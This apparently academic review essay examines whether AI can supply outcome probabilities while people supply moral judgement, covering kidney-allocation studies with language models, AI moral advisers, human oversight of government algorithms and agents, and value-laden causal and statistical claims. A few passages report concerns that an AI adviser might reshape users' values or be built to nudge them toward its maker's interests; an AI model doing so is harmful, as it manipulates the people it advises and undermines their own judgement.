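A more flexible model could handle thresholds, but it's harder to see what any model should do about the four participants who changed their minds about a feature while explaining it, or the six who weren't confident in their judgements. One participant picked a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." A survey would record that choice just as it would an easy one. With only 20 participants the proportions don't mean much, but even one such person is a problem for software presented as applying that person's values.

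Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and a lot of human oversight. One participant liked the idea of leaving the "cold math" to a computer to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. Supporters of dividing the work would find that alarming, since they want someone to feel responsible for the decision.

### How language models allocate kidneys

A developer could instead ask a language model directly who should get the kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the same choices people had faced in earlier studies. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and include GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so current models may behave differently.

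When one patient was better off on every relevant feature, the models agreed with the great majority of people, but they differed over trade-offs. People mostly put age ahead of drinking habits, but might still choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured patients with fewer dependents, the opposite of what most people did.

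The models were also much more decisive than people. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in all kinds of cases and the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option, for example as "I need more information", made little difference. The models also gave almost the same answers every time. Between 0.2% and 6% of their answers differed from their most common choice, compared with 17% for people. This is weaker evidence than the coin flips, because it compares one model's repeated answers with the answers of many people who disagree with each other. Each person who chose the coin flip could have picked a patient instead.

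None of this proves that the models were wrong. If human moral judgement is as biased as Giubilini and Savulescu believe, a good adviser should sometimes disagree with the majority. But someone has to show that the disagreement is an improvement, and always choosing the lighter drinker, whatever the patients' ages and health, doesn't look like one. Overconfidence is harder to excuse, because users most need to know when a case is close, and a firm recommendation hides this.

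Further training helped with some of this. Dickerson and colleagues trained four smaller models on choices made by 132 people and tested them on other choices by the same people. The best model went from predicting 58% of the choices correctly to predicting 77%, about as many as a simple decision tree. The models also learned to flip coins, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped one.

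### What people want from an adviser

In *Capable but Amoral?* (Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues, 2022), participants made ethical decisions about drone missions, some in search and rescue and some in defence. Each participant worked with a human or AI expert, who either gave advice or made decisions that the participant could veto. Participants considered the AI more capable and the human more morally trustworthy, but they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. Perceived competence therefore seems to have mattered more than moral trust, even in these moral decisions. Participants held the AI less responsible than the human expert, and assigned part of the responsibility to the people who had programmed and sold it.

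Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied agreement with an adviser's decision separately from agreement with its reasons. They gave 121 people in the US and UK a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended the party because going shows care. Another recommended it as a way to build a reputation. The third recommended staying home because a friendship lasts longer if people don't overextend themselves.

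Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision. The adviser that shared their reasons but recommended the opposite decision got 40% of the choices, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision got 31%, and the one that shared only their decision got 29%. Park and colleagues suggest that people may like to hear an alternative argued from values they already hold.

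A less flattering explanation is that people simply chose advisers who recommended what they already wanted to do. The "opposite" decision was the opposite of what the questionnaire implied, and the questionnaire could be wrong about what a participant would actually have done. If it was wrong 40% of the time, the third adviser would get 40% of the choices and the other two would share the rest about equally, which is roughly what happened. Park and colleagues acknowledge that measured values may not match people's decisions, and the results can't rule this explanation out.

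The findings on delegation are clearer. Participants considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology or screening job candidates, and could refuse all three advisers. They refused all three in 12% of cases when they would only consult the adviser, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act for them. The consulting and acting rates can be compared fairly because they cover the same six tasks, but drafting involved different ones. All the choices were hypothetical. People with stronger value preferences were more likely to refuse advice and drafts, which is a problem for the artificial moral advisor because it could apply these users' values most easily.

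### When the values run out or change

The party dilemma also shows a problem with advice of the form "if these are your values, do this". The replies were written by a language model, which could generate an argument for either decision based on care for a friend. Human annotators usually recognised the intended value in both. Knowing that someone cares about their friends therefore doesn't settle whether they should go to the party.

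Kidney allocation has the same difficulty. "Save the most life" could mean adding the most years, helping the most people or treating whoever would die first. Most of the people Keswani and colleagues interviewed could say which features mattered more, but not exactly how much more, and close cases depend on those exact weights.

Defenders can reply that a good adviser would notice this and say so. In the surgeon's case, it could say "operate if you put *x* above 60" instead of "you care about survival, so operate". This is sensible, but the adviser would then be doing the same job as the tipping-point screen that supporters of the division already recommend. The two views really differ only if the adviser also suggests what *x* should be.

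Once the adviser does that, it may change the values it is supposed to serve. Giubilini and Savulescu hope it will, and describe the ideal adviser as "perhaps even persuader". Lara and Deckers expect their assistant to be more persuasive than a human conversation partner. Later experiments have found that AI can change people's moral views. Giubilini and Savulescu defend the advice on the grounds that it follows from the user's own values. That defence fails if those values came from the adviser, even though there is nothing wrong with changing one's mind after a good conversation.

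A manufacturer could also design an adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company, as Erler and Müller (2023) warn in *AI as IA*. They suggest certifying moral advisers, as human advisers are certified, and having the software justify every recommendation in detail. Certification might catch deliberate steering, but a justification offers less protection if the software can write a convincing one for either option. It would help more to have the adviser also argue for the other option from the same values, so that the user can see whether those values favour one side.

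In decisions about kidneys, as in those about bail, similar people would be treated differently if each AI adviser applied its user's values. Keswani and colleagues suggest borrowing from citizens' assemblies, in which a selected group of people discuss a policy and try to agree on it. The doctor would then use the software to get moral advice from the public.

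## The case for not relying on the operator

Whether software sets out consequences or gives moral advice, someone still has to use it well, and sceptics doubt that operators usually can. Suppose a child welfare agency buys a system that lists what would probably happen to a child with and without an investigation, and leaves the decision to a caseworker. The caseworker has four minutes per call, can't see where the figures come from, and has to write to a manager to justify every decision not to investigate. The caseworker is supposed to weigh the consequences, but will probably investigate whenever the figures look bad. If a journalist asks whether the system works well, the agency can reply that a professional makes every decision.

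So the division of work could keep a bad system in use by making it look safe.

### Green's argument

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that machines make alone, fourteen stress that a person has discretion to disagree, and seven say the person's involvement should be "meaningful".

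Green first argues that people mostly can't do what these documents require. A rule against purely automated decisions is easy to satisfy, because anyone can click "approve". Discretion helps only if people override the algorithm when it is wrong, and they tend to override it at the wrong times. In several parts of the United States, judges often detained defendants whom the algorithm had recommended releasing, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Meaningful involvement is supposed to include understanding the algorithm and considering other relevant factors, but explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and people who see a risk score tend to give risk more weight. Green cites an exception in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the errors made by a tool for screening reports of child neglect.

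If oversight doesn't work, requiring it gives false reassurance. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a defendant is to be arrested again. The court still let judges use the tool if they exercised discretion, and upheld Loomis's sentence on the grounds that it would have been the same without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and has to be good enough to justify any change it does cause. A judge's discretion doesn't make the score more accurate. Oversight also shifts blame to the operator. After a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest in Detroit, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96% of the time.

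Green concludes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. Green would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by police, however accurate they became. For other uses, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs.

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm involved where research shows a benefit | Only people |
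| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm involved where research shows a benefit |

An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would have to test the combination, first with laypeople in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then with practitioners such as judges. It could adopt the algorithm only if decisions improved and people proved able to oversee it. It would also have to publish its case, which the public or an elected body would approve or reject. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, in which the city council decides.

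Most of Green's evidence is about recommendations and risk scores, so it doesn't refute the case for a system that only describes consequences. Green calls the potential for better oversight an "open empirical question" and names decision support without recommendations as a promising direction. But one of Green's reasons for pessimism still applies. Agencies adopt algorithms because the software predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions. A surgeon who only has to supply U doesn't need to estimate P better than the software, but does need to notice when the figures don't fit the patient, which can be just as hard.

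### Agents and fading skills

Green was mostly writing about software that produces a single prediction. AI agents carry out a series of steps by themselves, which gives the operator much more to check. An agent might search a hospital's records, pick out similar patients and calculate the surgeon's table of outcomes. If it picked patients much fitter than the surgeon's patient, the table would still look normal because the mistake would be several steps back.

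*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the way companies build and deploy agents hinders oversight. Users have to pursue their own goals while following a fast stream of plans and actions and repeatedly approving requests, and eventually they stop paying attention to what they approve.

Long use makes this worse. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation" in which the more a system does, the less practice the operator gets, so the operator is least prepared to step in when it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues think this now applies to agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users who approve anything fluent teach the agents to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim.

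The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and some of the evidence that skills fade is thin. For example, programmers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI are weak evidence about a surgeon's judgement after five years of using AI. But supporters of oversight share the concern. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), including Miller, propose a framework for effective oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, and they accept that using AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it.

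Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the operator as overseer and support them in that role. Operators would record their own view before seeing the agent's, and could choose not to see the agent's view. The agent would wait for the operator to check any consequential step before taking it. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They would also drop targets that reward speed and bar people from giving approvals they benefit from.

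Employers could also plant known errors in the output and see whether the operator catches them. Someone who misses them may need a break or more training. A hospital would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge performance. But like breaks and rotation, it still works when the operator's judgement is failing.

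### Letting the AI check the person

In military, police and rescue operations, the usual plan is for an AI to choose and a person to supervise. In *Who is controlling whom?*, Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023) suggest reversing these roles, so that the person chooses and the AI steps in if it detects a likely mistake, perhaps with the power to veto.

Christen and colleagues rely on two experiments. In one, participants watched the beginnings of recorded landings in a moon-landing game and predicted whether the craft would land safely. They were right 68% of the time when a human was flying and 58% when an AI was, and didn't realise they were worse at predicting the AI. In the other, Tolmeijer and colleagues' study of drone missions, people considered the AI capable but held it less responsible. These results are a reason to doubt that people can supervise AI, but neither experiment had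 an AI check a person. Christen and colleagues accept that no one has yet shown that AI can predict human mistakes well enough.

Their example makes the effect on responsibility clearer. A drone carrying a bomb is heading for a stadium, and wherever the defenders bring it down, people will probably die. Under the usual plan, the AI picks a park because few people are there, and a hurried supervisor agrees. There turns out to be a kindergarten party in the park, and the supervisor takes the blame for a choice they could hardly have second-guessed. With the roles reversed, the operator checks who is in the park and picks a site where more people are likely to die. The AI recommends the park instead, and the operator makes the final decision. Christen and colleagues think the operator is then rightly responsible, having made a real moral choice.

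But the operator in this example hasn't made a mistake. The AI counts deaths, while the operator gives extra weight to children, so they disagree about U. If the AI had a veto, its designers' values would replace the operator's moral judgement. Christen and colleagues leave open when a person could override a veto. It would be safer for the AI to query only facts, such as how many people are in the park.

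Clinics in Nairobi already use a milder version, without a veto. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe AI Consult, which uses a language model to review clinicians' notes as they work. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers optional advice, and a red alert pops up that the clinician must read before continuing, though the clinician still makes the decision. Across 39,849 visits, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of visits in which the first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning rather than losing skills, though they may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. Korom works for the company that runs the clinics, and some of the co-authors work for OpenAI, which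 made the model.

A randomised trial of the tool in 9,691 patients was less encouraging (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Experts who reviewed the notes found that diagnoses and treatment plans did improve.

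The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered about 92% of the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases. So a system with the roles reversed still depends on the operator, because someone has to act on the alert.

### Colleagues, managers and the people affected

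Whether clinicians act on an alert can depend on other people. The Nairobi team first considered running the check when a patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. But Korom and colleagues explain that by then the clinician had often told the patient the plan and was uncomfortable going back on it, so the team moved the check earlier.

In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that the quality of oversight depends on professionals' relationships with colleagues, developers and the people affected by decisions. Professionals develop expertise partly by consulting each other, and a precise score or well-written answer from an AI may give them less reason to ask a colleague. They also need to work with developers, who may not understand how a court or hospital runs. Someone affected by a decision, such as a parent, may be the only one who knows that an agency's records are out of date.

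Managers matter because they control time and authority. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue from fieldwork in a biology laboratory that tests AI agents that people can intervene in time only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and have real control over it. Operators can't arrange all this themselves, so the companies that build and deploy agents have to. If the caseworker finds that the system keeps misjudging one kind of family, somebody at the agency has to be willing to fix it or switch it off.

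Gaube and colleagues divide this work into layers. A radiologist corrects a single report, a system designer looks for declining accuracy across many reports, and a compliance officer can order retraining. This can catch errors that no one could spot in a single case. But adding overseers doesn't always make a system safer. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other.

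Banks's theory explains why the isolated caseworker is likely to fail, but not how much difference colleagues would make. To find out, researchers could compare the errors caught by operators who can consult colleagues with those caught by operators who can't.

### Taking the operator out

*Humans Out of the Loop* (Himmelreich, 2026) goes further than Green, who doesn't want algorithms to run unsupervised. Himmelreich argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they follow AI advice least when it would help them most. Decision-makers should commit in advance to following the AI, just as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he couldn't resist the Sirens. If decision-makers don't, others may make that commitment for them.

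Defenders of the operator reply that most of these failures come from poor implementation. According to Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, oversight is effective if the person has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, has self-control (including the ability to keep paying attention) and has the right intentions. The caseworker with four minutes per call has little such power or knowledge, but the agency could provide more of both. Sterz and colleagues consider the evidence on oversight mixed, and point out that operators have caught errors in some studies. They also describe a design in which software offers a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. This improved accuracy in some tasks.

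A sceptic can answer that if agencies hardly ever provide the right conditions, it is little comfort that they could.

The defenders' other reply, which is harder to answer, is that someone still has to make the value choice when the operator's judgement is removed. A surgeon who commits in advance to following software that minimises deaths accepts its designers' *x* of 100 for every patient. Himmelreich's argument works best for P, because a surgeon who tends to overrule accurate survival estimates on a hunch might well do better to be bound by them. But software that takes no input from patients about *x* has no better value for it than the surgeon does.

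Green's proposal of public approval would at least let citizens or their representatives choose the weights, but it wouldn't help a patient like Alice, whose reasons are her own. Green's table leaves decisions like hers mostly to people.

### What would count as proof

Green would assume that oversight doesn't work until an agency shows that it does, in tests with the people who will use the system. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, but they warn that this is difficult to test. Green could accept that standard. The conditions that Sterz and colleagues list are useful for designing the operator's job, but it is hard to tell whether operators know enough without seeing whether they catch errors. Himmelreich's argument would weaken if operators turned out to follow good advice more often in difficult cases.

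Both sides need studies like the Nairobi trial, but the standard of evidence is hard to meet. Treatment failed for only about one patient in fifty, so even with more than 9,000 patients the trial couldn't rule out either a useful benefit or a small harm.

Green objects to algorithms that are unjust even when they are accurate, and no trial could resolve that objection. Effective oversight would only make these algorithms harder to oppose, so the public has to decide whether to use them at all.

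A surgeon can catch wrong figures without exercising moral judgement. A hospital could test for moral judgement by adapting the idea of planted errors, using simulated cases in which the probabilities stay the same but the patient's wishes differ. A surgeon whose decision never changes with those wishes isn't supplying the judgement that the division of work requires.

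## Whether causes can be described without moral judgement

The division of work assumes that software can supply probabilities (P) without mixing in value judgements (U). Critics doubt this because someone has to choose which outcomes to report, what to measure, which factor to call the cause and how much evidence is enough. A surgeon who adapts decisions to each patient's wishes is supplying moral judgement, but may be working from a table of outcomes that already contains someone else's. Defenders answer only some of the critics' objections well.

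### Which outcomes to report

If the surgeon's software reported only survival, which is 70% with the operation and 50% without it, it would in effect set *x* at 100, just as software that recommends whatever minimises deaths would. If it reported only the chance of being alive and well, the figures would be 20% with the operation and 50% without it. Both pairs of figures are correct, but the second makes the operation look much worse than not operating, because it counts survival with lasting harm as no better than death.

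Whenever developers merge two outcomes, they decide that the difference doesn't matter. The full table with three outcomes solves the problem here, but "lasting harm" may combine mild pain with the loss of an arm. Developers also have to decide whether to count deaths within a month or within five years, and whether to include the strain on the patient's family.

No list of outcomes can be complete. For example, no developer would have listed the birth that Alice hopes to live to see. Developers can improve the list by asking former patients what they wish they had known and letting new patients add outcomes, but it would still reflect somebody's view of what is worth knowing.

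### What the software measures

Software can only predict what somebody has recorded, and the records may not contain the outcome that matters. When they don't, developers use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for that outcome.

A child welfare agency wants to know whether a child will come to harm, but its records show events in its own system, such as whether someone reported the family again. A family whose neighbours often call the hotline will have many reports, and a child whom nobody sees can suffer for years without any. A score that accurately predicts new reports could therefore still predict harm poorly.

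Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, studied the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), a form on which caseworkers rate a family's risk factors. More than 30 American states have adopted it, and developers have built its data into more complex algorithms. WARM assesses the long-term chance of another report or more abuse, but caseworkers mostly want to know whether a child is in danger now.

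Saxena and colleagues used WARM's factors to predict the overall risk rating, as a developer might. A poor rating for "cooperation with agency" raised the predicted risk more than any other factor. This factor measures how parents respond to the caseworker, but a mother who argues with the caseworker may still keep her child safe. Caseworkers score cooperation, so their ideas about how a good parent treats officials can influence what looks like a factual prediction.

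The study also compared WARM with caseworkers' notes about the same families. In 31.5% of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, caseworkers had marked that factor "no risk" on the form. This doesn't prove that the form was wrong, since the same caseworkers filled in both. Some of the disagreements may make sense, such as when a caseworker records serious past abuse on the form but writes in the notes that the child is now safe because a parent has stepped in. But then "risk" means different things in the two records, and software trained on the form would use only one of those meanings.

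*Ethics and governance of trustworthy medical artificial intelligence* (Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes a well-known medical case of the same problem, in which an algorithm used the cost of patients' health care to represent how much care they needed. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so the algorithm rated them as healthier than they were.

Developers can sometimes fix measurement errors without making a moral judgement, for example by measuring illness directly instead of measuring cost. But when every available measure is flawed, they have to choose who will bear the errors. In child protection, predicting new reports exposes families with watchful neighbours to more investigations, while predicting hospital admissions would miss children whose injuries never reach a hospital.

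### Which factor is "the" cause

Most events have many causes, and people usually mention only one or two. In *Causal judgment and moral judgment* (Knobe and Fraser, 2008), a philosophy department's receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them. Professors are supposed to buy their own, but they take them too. One Monday an assistant and Professor Smith each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left.

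Each participant rated one of two statements, that Professor Smith caused the problem or that the assistant did, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average was 5.2 for the professor and 2.8 for the assistant. Yet each had taken one pen, and the problem would not have occurred if either had left theirs on the desk. The only relevant difference was that the professor had broken a rule.

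In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) explain this by how people imagine alternatives. A student who fails a test might think "if only I'd drunk less last night", but not "if only a lion had eaten the teacher", although either would have prevented the failure. People mostly imagine replacing something abnormal, meaning unusual or against a rule, with something normal, and they call the abnormal thing the cause. Hitchcock and Knobe think this habit is useful because it directs attention to what is most worth changing; for example, it makes more sense to stop the professor taking pens than to stop the assistant.

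Alicke had proposed a different explanation, that people call something the cause because they want to blame someone. In *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), 174 students read about John, who hits another car while driving at about 40 mph in a 30 mph zone. Some read that he was hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and others that he was hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine. His speed and the other driver's injuries were the same in both versions, and each story included another possible cause, such as oil on the road. Of the 87 students who read about the present, 43 named John as the primary cause, compared with 69 of the 87 who read about the cocaine.

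To separate the two explanations, Hitchcock and Knobe looked for cases in which someone or something breaks a rule but nobody is to blame. In one, a patient can have a drug only if a pharmacist and a doctor both sign for it. The doctor signs despite a hospital policy against using it, and the patient recovers. People agreed more that the doctor's decision caused the recovery (3.9 out of 7) than that the pharmacist's did (2.5). In another, a machine short-circuits because two wires touch the battery, one of which isn't supposed to. People rated that wire 4.9 as the cause and the other 2.7. Blame can't explain these results, but it may still explain some of Alicke's, since John was breaking the speed limit whatever he wanted to hide.

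Part of the difficulty may lie in the word "caused", which Schwenkler and Sievers suggest people often use to assign responsibility. In *Cause, 'Cause', and Norm*, they ran a version of the pen experiment with an extra statement, that Professor Smith "took a pen". Participants agreed more that he "caused the problem" when the rules forbade him to take pens (5.32) than when they allowed it (3.70). The rules made almost no difference to their agreement that he took one (5.82 and 5.97). Schwenkler and Sievers admit that the two statements differ in other ways, because the shortage depended on two people and taking a pen on only one. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* defends the explanation based on imagined alternatives, partly because norms also strongly affect judgements about objects.

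This dispute hardly matters for decision support, because on any of these accounts an operator who reads that a parent "caused" a problem may be reading a judgement about what the parent should have done. People with different moral views may also pick different causes. Hitchcock and Knobe mention an experiment in which opponents and supporters of abortion rights made different causal judgements about the same acts. Moral judgements could easily affect which causes software names when it writes explanations in ordinary English, because people wrote its training data.

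The defenders have a very good reply, since they can separate a causal model from the selection of one cause in it. Suppose a girl misses a hospital appointment because her mother forgot it and the hospital didn't send a reminder. She would have got there if her mother had remembered or the hospital had sent a reminder. A causal model includes both facts and treats them alike. Someone who says that the mother's forgetfulness was the cause goes beyond the model by selecting one of them.

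Hitchcock and Knobe themselves say that causal structure is enough to predict what would happen if someone intervened. P(*o* | do(*a*)) requires only this kind of prediction. The caseworker needs to know how likely the girl is to attend if the agency sends a reminder, and can find out without deciding whose fault the last absence was. *Norms in Actual Causation* argues that even causation in the selective sense is better analysed without norms, despite the experiments.

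The reply solves the problem of "the" cause in principle, but a model with two hundred factors is unreadable, so developers still have to choose which ones to show. They could use a stated rule, such as showing the factors that the operator can change and that would make the most difference. This rule also reflects a view about what is useful, but it wouldn't single out the mother's forgetfulness merely because mothers are supposed to remember. The reply doesn't address missing outcomes or bad proxies, because the causal model would still be a model of new reports rather than of the outcomes they stand in for.

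### How much evidence is enough

The best-known argument that values enter science itself comes from the philosopher Richard Rudner, in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis.
3. To accept one, a scientist therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
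4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, morally, to make a mistake.
5. So making moral judgements is part of a scientist's job.

The philosophical argument from inductive risk concerns the risk of being wrong when one draws a conclusion from incomplete evidence. Rudner compares two hypotheses, that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient and that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Anyone would want much better evidence about the drug, because a mistake could kill people.

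Rudner argues that science requires value judgements because even a perfect scientist would have to decide when to stop asking for more evidence. He doesn't base this on scientists' biases or their need for values when choosing a research topic. He thinks defenders of value-free science can reply that a perfect scientist would keep biases out, and that choosing a topic comes before the science starts.

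The same question arises with the surgeon's software. Suppose three patients out of two thousand went blind after the operation, perhaps by coincidence. The developers have to decide whether to list blindness as a possible result. They would probably want less evidence before listing blindness than before listing a mild rash, because blindness is worse.

Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, argues that such decisions come up throughout a study, well before anyone states a conclusion. In a study completed in 1978, researchers gave rats different doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. Calling doubtful slides cancerous makes dioxin look more dangerous and could lead to needless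 regulation, while calling them healthy makes it look safer and could leave people exposed. An industry-sponsored re-examination found less cancer, and its results helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Douglas argues that when a slide is unclear, the person labelling it has to decide which mistake would be worse. Hospitals make the same kind of decision when they treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks to avoid missing a real one. Douglas doesn't think that values should settle what is true, or that evidence and values are the same thing.

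This extension matters for AI because developers often train medical software on images that people have labelled. If the labellers marked every doubtful scan as cancer, the software will tend to overestimate the chance of cancer. A surgeon will see only a percentage, with no sign that it partly reflects how much the labellers feared missing a tumour.

### Reporting probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejects Rudner's premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argues that they should only report how probable each hypothesis is and let other people decide what to do.

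Jeffrey imagines a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child, and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. That probability might be high enough for the monkey but too low for the child. A scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both well. If the scientist reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh it against what they stand to lose.

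This is almost exactly the division of work between AI explanation and human moral judgement, and it answers Rudner's argument about final conclusions. The software can report the probability that the operation will cause blindness without deciding whether that is a "real" risk, and the patient can decide whether to worry.

But Rudner had anticipated this answer. A scientist who reports that the probability is 30% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 30%, and has to decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is good enough. Jeffrey replies that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he considers Rudner's point one of the strongest objections to the view and concedes that the view's difficulties may be fatal.

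Douglas adds that, in practice, researchers often rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows exactly how unreliable. Researchers can't include an error in the final probability if they can't estimate its size. Jeffrey's answer also doesn't address the earlier choices about which outcome to predict. Even if calculated perfectly, a probability of survival leaves out lasting harm, and the probability of a new report is not the probability of harm to the child.

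### Hedged claims

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that defenders of the ideal have relied too much on exact probabilities. Scientists can instead make weaker claims, such as giving a range, reporting the results of several models, or saying "if we assume this, we find that". If they know very little, they can say so. Betz's example is the guidance given to authors by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The guidance distinguishes six levels of knowledge, from poorly understood processes to full probability distributions, and recommends a suitable kind of statement for each.

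Betz argues that this stops the regress. A scientist can keep weakening a claim until it is as certain as the claim that coal burns. Someone could still doubt it, but no sensible decision would depend on that doubt. A full statement of what the scientist doesn't know is itself well supported.

Hedging deals with more of the problems than Jeffrey's answer does. If the rat slides were read in three ways, the regulator could see all three estimates of the danger. A conditional statement can also show that a prediction relies on a proxy, as in "if new reports are a fair sign of harm, this child is at high risk", or that a recommendation considers only one outcome, as in "if only survival matters, the operation is better". These conditions don't supply the missing outcome or a better proxy, but they show the operator what the developers assumed.

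One response to Betz, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the IPCC still has to "translate" claims and that the argument from inductive risk applies to its work. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele revives Rudner's conclusion without assuming that advisers must simply accept or reject hypotheses.

There is also a trade-off between certainty and usefulness. A surgeon could be almost certain that the operation leaves between 5% and 90% of patients with lasting harm, but that range won't help anyone choose. To be useful, the software has to give a narrower range, which is more likely to be wrong, and how much risk is acceptable depends on how bad a mistake would be. Betz is right that a very cautious claim can avoid inductive risk, but decision support usually requires more informative claims.

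### Words that describe and judge at once

Hedging a claim also doesn't remove the value judgements in its wording. In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that facts and values are entangled in terms such as "cruel". Philosophers call these thick concepts because they both describe and evaluate. The description is hard to separate from the evaluation. For example, "causing great pain" is not a neutral substitute for "cruel", since surgeons caused great pain before anaesthetics without being cruel. Betz accepts that the defence of hedged claims doesn't answer this objection.

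"Neglect" is a thick concept too. It means roughly that a parent fails to provide care they ought to provide. A screen that shows a 30% chance of neglect therefore contains a moral judgement, however good the statistics are. If a ten-year-old spends two hours alone after school, whether that is neglect depends partly on what parents owe their children. Even the surgeon's table has this problem, since "alive and well" and "lasting harm" aren't purely descriptive. A patient who is used to walking with a stick may not think that needing one is much of a harm.

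Developers can often replace such words with more specific ones. If a system says "The child will be alone overnight at least once this year", the caseworker can judge how bad that is, and a patient learns more from "unable to climb stairs" than from "lasting harm". Someone still has to choose which facts to mention, and probably mentions nights alone because they seem bad for children. But the caseworker can see that fact and disagree about how bad it is.

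### Showing the choices

So the AI's share of the work can't be completely free of values. The division can still be useful, because some value choices affect the decision much less than others, and developers can show the operator many of these choices.

Suppose the hospital lost touch with one in ten of the patients who had the operation, and the developers counted them all as alive with lasting harm. That could produce the figures in the surgeon's table, but the developers could have counted the missing patients differently.

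| How the missing patients count | Alive and well | Alive with lasting harm | Dead | Operate if *x* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As alive and well | 30% | 40% | 30% | 50 |
| As alive with lasting harm | 20% | 50% | 30% | 60 |
| As dead | 20% | 40% | 40% | 75 |

Developers who fear overselling the operation might choose the last row. If the software shows all three, the surgeon doesn't have to rely on the developers' choice. In every row, the patient who put *x* at 40 should decline the operation and the one who put it at 90 should have it. For a patient who put it at 65, the decision depends on the row, so that patient has a reason to ask what happened to the missing people.

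The two sides of the debate agree more on this point than they seem to. Rudner wanted scientists to be precise about the value judgements they make, and Betz notes that Douglas also recommends stating results conditionally on values. The two sides still disagree about whether such results should be called value-free, but a hospital buying software doesn't need to settle that.

The software can't show every version of the table, because five choices with three options each would produce 243. It could show only the choices that would change the decision for this patient, which it can identify once it has a rough range for the patient's *x*. A child welfare agency would have to settle more of these choices in advance, because a caseworker can't redefine harm for every call. The agency could publish the outcomes and proxies it uses and let parents and former foster children challenge them. Some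 assumptions will still go undisclosed because nobody noticed making them.

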